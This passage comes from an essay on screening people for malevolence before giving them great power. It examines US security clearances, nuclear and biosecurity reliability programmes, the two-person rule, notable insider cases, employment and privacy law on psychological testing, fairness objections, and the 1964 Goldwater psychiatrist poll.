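Researchers would therefore have to test the measure on something more common, such as bullying or fraud, and hope that the results carried over. Research on the polygraph gives reason for caution. The 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The council's committee concluded that the results did not justify claims about screening, where the questions are vaguer and the truth is harder to establish. It also questioned whether lying about past drug use predicts future spying. Predicting a coup from how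 someone treated junior staff requires a similar inference, although bullying is more closely related to tyranny than drug use is to espionage.

### The candidates who prepare

Using a single figure for sensitivity means assuming that all malevolent people are equally easy to catch. The National Research Council was most concerned about serious security threats, who have the motive and the resources to learn how to beat a polygraph. The equivalent group for a malevolence test would be patient, self-controlled people who want power.

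Suppose that five of the ten malevolent candidates are impulsive and don't prepare, while the other five spend months practising. The test flags 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second, so on average it catches 4.5 impulsive people and 1.5 prepared ones, or 60% of the ten. If each prepared person would do ten times as much harm in office as an impulsive one, removing the people it catches would prevent only about 35% of the harm.

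Skilled deceivers who practised enough could fail the test less often than innocent candidates. If they failed 5% of the time and innocent candidates, who had not practised, failed 10% of the time, failing would be evidence that someone was not a skilled deceiver. A board that rejected everyone who failed would then slightly increase the share of skilled deceivers among the remaining candidates.

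## How nuclear, intelligence and biosecurity programmes vet people

Governments already vet the people they trust with secrets, nuclear weapons and deadly pathogens. They combine records, interviews and medical checks with years of observation, so someone who has rehearsed for one check may still fail another. The United States publishes many of its rules, which makes its programmes the easiest to examine.

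### A top-secret clearance, step by step

Suppose an intelligence agency offers an engineer called Mara a job on condition that she gets a top-secret clearance. She cannot apply for the clearance herself and needs an agency to sponsor her. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the steps.

Applicants for a US security clearance first fill in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on topics such as their past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. They must also state whether a health professional has ever diagnosed them with certain disorders, including antisocial personality disorder, so a callous person who has never been assessed can truthfully answer no.

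The agency then checks her identity, credit and any criminal record, and may let her start work on an interim clearance. An investigator verifies her answers and interviews her and people who know her. For a top-secret clearance, those people usually include former colleagues, neighbours and any recent ex-spouse, and the investigator also looks for people she did not name. The interviews resemble the informant reports that psychologists use, but the investigator does not score her traits. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination.

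Finally, an official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides, using the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. The table groups the guidelines roughly by main concern, although the risk of blackmail comes up under several.

| Main concern | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference; outside activities |
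| Openness to pressure or bribes | Sexual behaviour; financial considerations |
| Health and self-control | Alcohol consumption; drug involvement and substance misuse; psychological conditions |
| Honesty and respect for rules | Personal conduct; criminal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology |

Adjudicators consider personality mainly under two of the guidelines. Under "psychological conditions", they can count manipulative, deceitful, exploitative or violent behaviour against an applicant even without a diagnosis, and should ask a mental health professional for an opinion. Under "personal conduct", they can consider a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking.

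Suppose two of Mara's former assistants say that she threatened to ruin their careers unless they took the blame for her mistakes. The adjudicator would consider how serious and recent the threats were, what her motive was and whether she has changed, and would weigh the threats against the rest of her file. Any remaining doubt would count against her, unlike in a criminal trial.

The adjudicator judges whether Mara is loyal, reliable and able to protect secrets. Her threats matter because they cast doubt on her judgment and trustworthiness. If she bullied people but had no debts, no foreign ties and a perfect security record, adjudicators might disagree about whether to reject her. No guideline deals directly with how she would treat people if she had great power over them.

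Agencies enrol people who receive a security clearance in continuous vetting. Until recently, investigators re-examined clearance holders only every five to ten years. Now, according to Walsh and colleagues, an automated system regularly searches for signs of terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious payments, crime and credit problems, and checks public records and agency-specific information. Clearance holders must also complete a new questionnaire every five years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require agencies to evaluate every alert and teach the whole workforce what to report. The databases can reveal an arrest or a sudden debt within days, but they contain little about how someone treats subordinates, so the system still depends on colleagues being willing to report such behaviour.

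### The polygraph

A polygraph examiner records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during a series of questions. One common method compares reactions to relevant questions, such as "Have you given secrets to a foreign government?", with reactions to questions that make almost everyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever betrayed a friend?" In theory, a spy reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an honest person reacts more strongly to the others. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, and an honest applicant may be terrified of the question about spying.

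Polygraphs are not accurate enough to pick out a few spies among thousands of loyal staff. In the studies that the National Research Council reviewed in 2003, the typical AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in a handful of field studies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

The rules partly allow for doubts about polygraphs. Under SEAD 4, the US guidelines for security clearances, an agency may not act against someone only because an examiner thinks the polygraph charts show deception. But an applicant who refuses a required polygraph is normally denied a clearance.

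### Reliability programmes for nuclear work

People who work with nuclear weapons face closer supervision than most clearance holders. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last changed in 2022) covers military staff, civilians and contractors, and divides their posts into two levels. People in "critical" posts, such as submarine commanders, bomber pilots and missile crews, have both access to weapons and technical knowledge of them. People in "controlled" posts, including many guards and crane operators, have access without that knowledge. Cooks and clerks without access are outside the programme.

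A certifying official, who answers to the unit's commander, decides whether each person is reliable enough. The official reads the person's security investigation and personnel file, consults a medical officer who has screened the health records, and interviews the candidate. Drug tests are mandatory, and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraphs. A mental health consultation takes place only "when indicated", so many people can enter the programme without a psychological examination.

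Certified staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time and a year in total, or start permanent removal. Aggressive or antisocial behaviour, sexual harassment and a poor attitude can all count against someone. Removal is mandatory if the official loses confidence in someone's reliability. This discretion lets the official act on a disturbing pattern of behaviour without waiting for a diagnosis, but the official could also use it to punish a critic. As a safeguard, a second official reviews every permanent removal.

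The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) puts more weight on psychology. It covers people who work on nuclear explosives, have access to large quantities of weapons-grade material, or know the weak points in the security of nuclear shipments. A psychologist interviews each of them every year, and they take a psychological test on entry and every third year after that. The test must be scientifically validated for detecting tendencies that suggest poor reliability or judgment, which is a broader aim than detecting malevolence. If the test is a questionnaire, people could fake their answers.

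The programme also requires a yearly medical assessment, a supervisor's review and a check of the person's security file, along with random drug and alcohol tests. Anyone who takes five or more days of sick leave in a row must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Supervisors have a list of warning signs that includes deceitful behaviour, hostility towards colleagues, uncontrolled anger and sudden changes in mood. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off the work immediately, block their access and tell management within 24 hours.

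Temporary removal alone does not justify cutting someone's pay. A person who loses certification can ask for a hearing, but must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify an exception. The judge resolves any doubt against them and does not consider evidence that they have reformed since the decision.

The programme's legal basis may become less secure. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made the programme's regulations expire after five years unless the department renewed them. It withdrew the rule in July after receiving objections (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remained open.

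### The two-person rule

Because any of these checks can fail, nuclear forces also follow a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts, and each member of a pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for land-based missiles, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all.

Pairing staff reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose that 1% of certified staff would misuse a weapon if they could. If commanders pair them at random, both members would be dangerous in only 1 pair in 10,000. Now suppose that the rate is 3% among staff with only interim certification, whose background investigations are unfinished. If two of them were paired, both would be dangerous in 9 cases in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 if one of them were paired with a fully certified colleague. The Department of Defense forbids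 pairing two people who have only interim certification.

This calculation assumes that the two people act independently. But a manipulative officer might talk a partner into helping, or a senior officer might bully a junior one. The rule works best for visible acts, such as opening a warhead or turning a switch, and is harder to apply to someone who copies files at a desk. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, who had been one, took a large number of its documents in 2013.

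A major advantage of the two-person rule is that it doesn't depend on identifying the dangerous person. A patient, self-controlled psychopath who passes every interview still needs a willing or deceived partner.

### Checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens

US laboratories need federal approval to hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Before anyone can work with them, the FBI checks that person against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, but a cruel person with a clean record would pass. Approval normally lasts three years.

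Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents have also had to judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and keep checking afterwards. Staff must have a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. But laboratories design much of the process themselves, so one may use structured interviews and careful reference checks while another relies on a supervisor's opinion.

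In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, opposed creating a national reliability programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It found too little evidence that such programmes prevent insider attacks to justify the burden on research. A few long delays in approving staff can stall a small laboratory's vaccine research. But insider attacks are so rare that evidence would be scarce even if the programmes worked.

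### What removal rates reveal about effectiveness

Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that many common methods of managing insider risk have limited evidence of effectiveness. They call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security.

Few numbers on vetting are available, but Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, published removal figures for the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program covering 1975 to 1990. About 3% to 5% of the people in the program lost their certification each year, including roughly 5,100 of nearly 120,000 in 1975 and roughly 2,000 of 66,500 in 1990. The official reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, criminal convictions, mental or physical problems and poor attitude. The Department of Defense still requires yearly counts, but recent totals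 are hard to find in public sources.

At a rate of 4% a year, about a third of the people in the programme would lose their certification within ten years. Surely far fewer would have misused a nuclear weapon. The programme mostly removes people with ordinary problems, such as heavy drinking, that could cause an accident. Removing them may make nuclear work much safer, but the figures cannot show how many saboteurs the programme stopped, if any, because nobody knows what the people it removed would have done or how many others it deterred from applying.

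More direct evidence shows that people sometimes fail to report colleagues even when they are required to. In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that 92 missile officers at one base had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating without reporting it. The programme had certified these officers as reliable. Reporting a powerful or vindictive superior would be much harder than reporting a friend for cheating.

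A check at entry may also miss people who have not yet planned to abuse their access. In 2013, a British government agency published a study of more than 100 insider cases. About 6% of the insiders had joined their organisation intending to abuse their access, while about three quarters decided to do so later, on their own initiative. This supports continuous vetting, although a person's character may already have been visible when they joined.

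Agencies could measure more than they do by giving the same file to several adjudicators and publishing how often the adjudicators agree, or by putting invented warning signs in test files and counting how many investigators find them. These tests would show whether the procedures work as designed, but not whether they predict betrayal.

### Four people who got through

The FBI had plenty of warning signs about Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, but it checked its own staff too little once it trusted them. It never gave Hanssen a polygraph in his 25-year career. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an agent, told a supervisor that he was worried about Hanssen's unexplained cash, but nobody followed it up. In 1993, the FBI suspended Hanssen for five days for grabbing a female colleague. Investigators later spent years pursuing an innocent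 CIA officer, Brian Kelley, even though he passed a polygraph.

Snowden's case exposed a weakness in the background investigation. He was working for an NSA contractor when he gave secret documents to journalists in 2013. According to the Wall Street Journal, a government review of his 2011 reinvestigation found that investigators had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A private company, USIS, carried out the reinvestigation. In a separate case, the Justice Department accused USIS of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete.

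A better investigation might have raised doubts about Snowden, but a test for malevolence would have been irrelevant. He said he acted to expose mass surveillance, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records he revealed had been illegal. Vetting for loyalty to an agency can reject people whom screening for malevolence would pass, since someone who leaks evidence of wrongdoing may do so out of concern for others.

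Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In a 2011 report based on his psychiatric records, a panel of experts led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff described a long history of mental illness, stalking and break-ins that should have kept him from getting a clearance. He had signed forms that allowed the Army to seek information from the people who treated him, but officials did not pursue it far enough to discover his history.

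The panel's judgment of Ivins calls for some caution. Its members knew that the FBI considered him guilty when they read his records, and that knowledge can make any strange behaviour look like a warning. A National Academy of Sciences committee also concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. But the officials' failure to obtain the records was a serious lapse whether or not Ivins sent the letters.

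Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit in March 2015 and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the French investigators' report, he had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and the authorities had allowed him to fly on condition that the depression did not return. When he became ill again, he saw several doctors but hid the illness from his employer. One doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. The doctors did not alert the authorities, and German rules were unclear about when doctors could break confidentiality.

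The investigators thought Lubitz probably kept silent because he feared losing his licence. He had borrowed money for his training and had no insurance to replace his income if he could no longer fly. Stricter medical rules can lead more pilots to hide an illness. Suppose 100 pilots develop a serious mental illness, and 80 would seek help if their income were safe, but only 20 would if a diagnosis ended their career. The stricter system would leave 80 ill pilots flying instead of 20. Most people with depression are no danger to anyone, so punishing every diagnosis also harms many people for little benefit.

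US nuclear and clearance rules partly address the fear that seeking mental health care will harm a career. Adjudicators cannot hold counselling by itself against an applicant, and the Energy Department does not cut people's pay just because they are temporarily removed from duty. But a report could still end a career, and people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid doctors.

### Dark traits in insiders

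Several psychologists have argued that dark traits help explain why people betray an organisation. In a 2017 article for a CIA journal, Ursula Wilder wrote that psychopathy, narcissism and immaturity recur in spies, along with a personal crisis and an opportunity to spy. Such accounts rely heavily on spies who were caught. To show that the traits predict spying, researchers would also need to know how common those traits are among people in similar jobs who stayed loyal.

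Jones (2026), in *Traitors Among Us*, considers Machiavellianism the most dangerous of the dark triad traits in an insider. In his account, a psychopathic employee soon tells a lie that backfires, and a narcissistic one reacts badly to a challenge in a meeting. A Machiavellian employee plans ahead, encourages colleagues to share their secrets and has an innocent explanation ready. This employee resembles the patient, controlled type that worries Althaus and Baumann. But Jones argues from what psychologists know about the traits in general, and does not compare real insiders with other staff.

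Jones also describes two kinds of risky insider who are not malevolent. People with strong principles but little kindness may harm others for a cause. In a 2020 study by Jones and colleagues, people who claimed to know Bible stories that the researchers had invented were the most supportive of religious violence, while those who knew the real stories strongly opposed it. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested Iranian Muslims on ideas from the Qur'an. Kind people with weak principles may break rules out of sympathy. In an unpublished experiment, participants could earn a donation for children with cancer by correctly guessing a coin flip. The researchers told everyone to flip only once and rigged that flip to fail. Kind people with low integrity were the most likely to keep flipping until they won.

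Cheating to help sick children is very different from giving secrets to an enemy, but if Jones is right, a test for malevolence would miss many people who could cause serious harm, including someone a foreign agent persuades with a sad story. He recommends that organisations trust people but verify what they do, and watch for unusual behaviour and resistance to oversight, which can be noticed without guessing at an employee's motives.

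### Nobody screens the commander-in-chief

None of these programmes vets the people with the most power. SEAD 4 does not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or other federal judges whom the president appoints. It applies to some of the president's staff only as far as the president directs. Elected leaders receive secrets because voters gave them the office, and they need not first pass a background investigation or a review of their character.

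The gap between how staff and leaders are vetted is widest for nuclear weapons. A missile officer who drinks heavily, threatens colleagues or seems emotionally unstable can lose certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. The president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, does not go through the program. The two-person rule protects against an officer who acts without orders, but it offers little protection against a malevolent president who gives a valid order. Military officers check that the order really comes from the president, but no second official has to agree with it.

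Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch missiles in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

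## Employment law and the civil-liberty objections

Governments can vet their own staff far more freely than private employers can. US federal law usually bars companies from giving applicants the polygraph tests that intelligence agencies use, and it may also bar the psychological tests used in nuclear programmes. These limits matter because private companies build most of the world's most capable AI models.

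### Medical examinations

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 limits when an employer can require a medical examination. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination*, an employer may not examine applicants before offering them a job. After making a conditional offer, it may require an examination if it examines all new employees and keeps the results in separate, confidential files. Any examination it requires of current employees must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

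Some psychological tests count as medical examinations under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, says in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) that a test is medical if it provides evidence that would help to identify a mental disorder. A test is also more likely to count as medical if it uses medical equipment or measures how someone's body responds to a task. Tests that measure only things such as honesty, tastes and habits are not medical examinations.

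*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned three brothers who worked for a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. Employees who wanted a promotion had to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). One question was whether they commonly heard voices without knowing where the voices came from. The MMPI measures tendencies such as depression and paranoia, and clinicians can use high scores in diagnosis. Anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests could not be promoted.

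The company argued that it was measuring only ordinary moods, such as a fan's sadness when a favourite team loses the World Series. The judges questioned why it would deny someone a promotion over a passing mood. They held that the MMPI was a medical examination regardless of how the company scored it, because the test was partly meant to reveal mental illness and was likely to hold back people with mental illnesses. The company never argued that the test was a business necessity, so the court did not decide whether it was.

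The ruling binds federal courts in only three states. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits and argues that the Seventh is right. In a 1998 case, the Eighth Circuit had accepted the MMPI for police applicants because it considered psychological screening relevant to police work.

The law could treat a malevolence questionnaire differently depending on what it measures. A questionnaire about sincerity and greed resembles an honesty test, while one about narcissism or psychopathy is closer to the MMPI, because people with narcissistic or antisocial personality disorder would probably score high on it.

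A company could avoid the problem by testing only after making an offer, but it would lose much of the benefit, because screening works best when a board can compare several good candidates. The ADA allows medical tests of applicants only after a real offer. The EEOC accepts that a police department might make 50 offers for 25 jobs if it expects about half to fall through, but a board could hardly make five real offers for one chief executive job.

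If a board withdrew an offer on safety grounds because of a disability, it would have to show that the person posed a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation could reduce to an acceptable level. When malevolence is rare, even a very good test flags mostly innocent people, so a failed test alone would be weak evidence of such a threat.

### Lie detectors, brain scans and DNA

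The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), the Act does not cover governments as employers. Some security firms and drug companies may use polygraphs on applicants, and other employers may use them on employees whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in a theft or similar loss.

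The federal government can also polygraph contractors' employees who do intelligence work, but *29 C.F.R. Subpart B—Exemptions* does not let the contractors run those tests themselves. An AI company therefore cannot normally polygraph its own applicants, even for jobs with access to model weights that a foreign government would like to steal.

The U.S. Code's *§2001. Definitions* (2024) defines a lie detector as a device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes voice stress analysers but excludes written honesty tests. The seller of a startle test could argue that it is not a lie detector because it measures callousness, not honesty. But the test would then look more like a medical examination, because it uses electrodes to measure a bodily response. The EEOC exempts polygraphs from the ADA's rules on medical examinations because they assess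 whether people believe what they are saying, which a startle test does not do.

US employers cannot legally screen job applicants with genetic scores, because the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits them from using genetic information in hiring and, with narrow exceptions, from asking for it.

The table shows how these federal laws would probably apply to a private employer's tests.

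| Test | Before a job offer | After a conditional offer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty questionnaire | Usually legal | Usually legal |
| Dark tetrad questionnaire | Unclear | Legal if all new staff in the job take it |
| PCL-R assessment | Probably illegal | Legal on the same terms |
| Startle test or brain scan | Probably illegal | Legal on the same terms, unless it counts as a lie detector |
| Polygraph | Illegal for most employers | Illegal for most employers |
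| Genetic score | Illegal | Illegal |

### Intrusive questions and background checks

Applicants have also challenged tests for invading their privacy. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation* (1991), the California Court of Appeal considered a test that Target gave to applicants for jobs as store security officers, who carried handcuffs but no guns. Applicants had to answer 704 true-or-false questions, including whether they believed in the second coming of Christ and whether they felt strongly attracted to members of their own sex. A firm of psychologists rated each applicant on five traits and advised Target whether to hire them.

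Target had never formally validated the test, although it had tried the test on 17 or 18 of its more successful officers. The applicants' side suggested that the test rejected 61% of qualified people, which would mean a specificity of 39%. The court held that Target needed a compelling interest to justify the intrusion and that the questions had to be relevant to the job. Target had not shown that religion or sexual orientation affected how well anyone would do the work.

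The decision did not become a lasting precedent. The California Supreme Court set it aside in January 1992 to review the case, but Target settled in 1993 at a cost of more than $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Target to Pay $2 Million in Testing Case* (1993). In 1994, the court held in a case about drug tests for college athletes that a compelling interest is not always necessary. Courts now usually weigh the intrusion against the reasons for it.

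A company choosing a chief executive would have better reasons for screening than Target had, but it would still need to show that its questions were relevant. The PCL-R's items on promiscuity and short marriages would be hard to defend. Questions about enjoying other people's pain are also intimate, but they are much more closely related to the danger.

The government has more freedom as an employer. In the US Supreme Court case *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract workers at a NASA laboratory objected to a new background check. None held a sensitive post, and many had worked there for decades. The form sent to their references asked about any reason to doubt the workers' honesty and any "adverse information" on matters such as their emotional stability and general behaviour.

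The court allowed the questions. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects the privacy of personal information, but it found the questions reasonable for an employer and noted that the Privacy Act limits who can see the answers. The government did not have to prove that the questions were necessary or that it had chosen the least intrusive method. Under the ruling, an agency could probably ask a candidate's former colleagues about cruelty, but the court did not decide whether an agency could require a brain scan.

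### California's rules on reports about character

Asking former colleagues may be the most promising way to find malevolent people, but California regulates this closely when a company hires an outside firm to do it. The California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the investigation will cover, get written permission and provide a copy of the report on request. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, puts statutory damages for violations at $10,000 and also describes the state's own ban on medical and psychological examinations of applicants.

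Eileen Connor, a school bus driver, sued under the reporting law after her employer hired a firm to check drivers' criminal records, past addresses and work history. She said the company had not given proper notice or obtained her written permission, according to Proskauer's *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018). The company argued the law was unconstitutionally vague because it overlapped with a law on credit reports. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018), so employers must comply with both laws where they overlap.

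The Act generally bars reports from including adverse information more than seven years old, so an outside firm screening for malevolence could not report a former roommate's account of cruelty from 15 years earlier. The California Civil Code lifts the time limit if a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for such records.

The other rule, from the California Civil Code, applies when an acquaintance gives the firm adverse information about a candidate in an interview. The firm must try to confirm it with a second person who has direct and independent knowledge, unless the acquaintance is the best possible source. The rule makes some true accusations unusable, but it also protects candidates from rivals with a grudge.

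A company can avoid many of these restrictions by having its own staff call references, although under EEOC guidance they may not ask friends or former employers anything the company could not ask the applicant. The disclosure rules also do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects someone of misconduct.

Most leading US AI companies are based in California. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a few sensitive AI jobs. It quotes Tom Lyons, a counterintelligence specialist who told the US Senate that companies should not have to share security assessments with the people they assess. The article also discusses federal help with vetting.

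### European limits on data and AI

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits employers from processing health data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that applicants can consent freely when refusing might keep them from getting the job. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A psychopathy score might therefore count as health data even if the report never mentioned a disorder.

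The GDPR also restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. If a company automatically rejected every applicant whom a testing firm's software scored above a cut-off, it would need a specific legal basis, such as explicit consent. It would also normally have to let applicants contest the result and request a human review. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The restrictions would still apply if a manager merely approved whatever the software recommended.

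The EU's AI Act adds two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. One prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this ban also covers job applicants, so an employer could not use software to check a candidate's face for signs of pleasure at pictures of suffering. A company might claim the safety exception for a post that controls dangerous technology, but the Commission interprets that exception narrowly.

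The ban does not cover a program that looks for signs of cruelty in a candidate's old emails, because written text is not biometric data. The Act classes many AI systems used in hiring as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight, but a 2026 amendment postponed those duties until December 2027.

The other ban covers AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It mainly concerns police and organisations acting for them, so it would not usually apply to an employer trying to predict bullying. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

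### Judging people by traits they did not choose

A lawful test can still be unfair. One objection is that we should judge people by what they do. A callous person may keep every promise and never hurt anyone, and a board that rejects them because of a test score treats them as dangerous despite that record. But every appointment involves predicting how someone will behave, and boards already prefer calm candidates to anxious ones, even when the anxious ones have never panicked in a crisis.

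That reply depends on accurate prediction, and predictions based on dark traits are often poor. Past conduct usually gives firmer grounds. If a board learned that a candidate had threatened three assistants, the candidate could at least dispute the facts. But a board that looked only at conduct would clear malevolent people who were patient and self-controlled enough to keep a spotless record.

People also do not choose the genes and childhoods that help form their personalities. But refusing someone a job need not imply blame. An airline that turns down a pilot with poor eyesight does so to protect its passengers.

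If glasses correct a pilot's sight, an airline no longer has a good reason to refuse to hire the pilot. Similarly, a board should first ask whether independent audits and a second signature on major decisions would make a callous executive safe enough. These safeguards would be less effective against someone with the power to dismiss the auditors.

### No one has a right to exceptional power

The main reply to these objections is that nobody has a right to run a country or a company that could transform the world. Someone turned down as chief executive can still work, speak freely and live as they like, so those who choose leaders may act on weaker evidence than a criminal court would require. Just Security proposes matching the level of scrutiny to a person's access, with basic checks for most AI staff and rigorous ones for the few who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards.

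This reply is strongest when a post carries great power that others cannot easily check, there are other good candidates, and the screening result affects only that appointment. It does not allow a board to reject people for any reason it likes. No one has a right to become a judge, but a government that rejected every Catholic would still wrong Catholic candidates. A test that wrongly flagged autistic people more often than others would be similarly unfair to them.

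Whether refusing someone a post is a punishment also depends on what happens afterwards. If their test result leaked, they might lose friends and later jobs, or a former spouse might use it in a custody dispute. A founder removed from a company they spent 15 years building loses much more than an outsider who is turned down, so removal calls for stronger evidence. In elections, voters also have an interest in being free to choose a candidate whom a test would reject.

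### Stigma and privacy

People with psychiatric diagnoses already face prejudice at work. The ADA National Network's *Revisiting Disability-Related-Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA* explains that employers used to screen out people with hidden conditions, such as mental illness, regardless of their ability. A malevolence test could bring back some of this exclusion and also penalise people who are merely unconventional. One of Target's scales measured how far applicants accepted traditional values, and the court in *Soroka* thought it might count against gay applicants. A government could go further and label its critics as disordered, as the Soviet Union did.

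Test designers can reduce these risks by dropping questions about manner and conventional beliefs, and by publishing error rates for different groups. But antisocial personality disorder is largely defined by deceit, aggression and disregard for others, so even a valid test would flag many people who have it. Defenders of screening would have to argue that their dangerous conduct justifies rejecting these people, whatever the diagnosis. That argument is much weaker for someone who behaved badly at 20 but has treated people well for the 20 years since.

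The usual reply to the privacy objection is that candidates for powerful posts can refuse the test and do something else. They usually have better alternatives than an applicant for a shop job, so their consent is more freely given. But a candidate cannot consent on behalf of a former spouse or a friend whose private information ends up in the screening file.

Screening files can also leak. In *NASA v. Nelson*, the Supreme Court considered this risk but did not think the mere possibility of a data breach made the background-check questions unconstitutional, according to a summary of the case by EPIC, a privacy group. Four years later, the US government announced that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Keeping only a pass or fail result and destroying the raw answers would reduce the damage from such a theft, but would make it harder for a candidate to challenge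 a mistake.

Keeping results confidential also conflicts with one purpose of screening, which is to warn the public about dangerous leaders. Publishing the results, however, would expose everyone the test wrongly flagged.

### From a few posts to ordinary jobs

Screening introduced for a few dangerous jobs can spread to ordinary ones. Employers had used the inventories behind Target's test to screen police officers, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators before Target gave them to applicants for jobs catching shoplifters. The background check in the NASA case became mandatory for federal civil-service candidates in 1953, and the government later extended it to contractors in non-sensitive jobs.

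Defenders of screening can point out that legislatures can prevent it from spreading to other jobs. In 1988, Congress banned most polygraph testing by private employers but exempted particular kinds of work. A law on malevolence tests could list the posts that justify them and prohibit their use elsewhere, though companies that sell the tests would benefit from a longer list.

The argument for screening powerful people also counts against screening everyone else. Suppose that hiring a malevolent shop guard does three times as much harm as losing a good one. Rejecting an applicant is then worthwhile only if they are more than 25% likely to be malevolent. With the test and base rate from the example of 1,000 candidates, a flagged applicant is about 8% likely to be malevolent, so the shop should hire them anyway. If employers tested a million applicants for such jobs and rejected everyone flagged,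 they would turn away about 99,000 harmless people.

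## Judging political leaders from a distance

Even if a politician refuses to take a test, others can still study their speeches, decisions and past conduct. Psychiatrists, psychologists and historians have tried to judge leaders' characters this way, usually without meeting them. One early attempt went so badly that American psychiatrists adopted an ethical rule against the practice.

### The 1964 poll

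In July 1964, just after the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, *Fact* magazine's publisher, Ralph Ginzburg, and its managing editor, Warren Boroson, decided to publish an issue about Goldwater's mind. According to *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the libel case that followed, Boroson told a union leader before starting any research that the article would trace Goldwater's belligerence to doubts about his masculinity. Boroson and Ginzburg then asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president.

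Of the 2,417 psychiatrists who replied, 571 said they did not know enough about Goldwater, 657 called him fit and 1,189 called him unfit. Those 1,189 were 64% of those who gave an opinion but less than 10% of the psychiatrists asked, and those who disliked Goldwater may have been more eager to reply.

The covering letter also pushed psychiatrists towards one answer. It asked whether Goldwater seemed callous to the needy and stated as fact that he had suffered two nervous breakdowns, which the editors had only read about in magazine articles. It said psychiatrists preferred his opponent, Lyndon Johnson, by ten to one, but left out that two thirds of psychiatrists in the same survey favoured a Democrat anyway.

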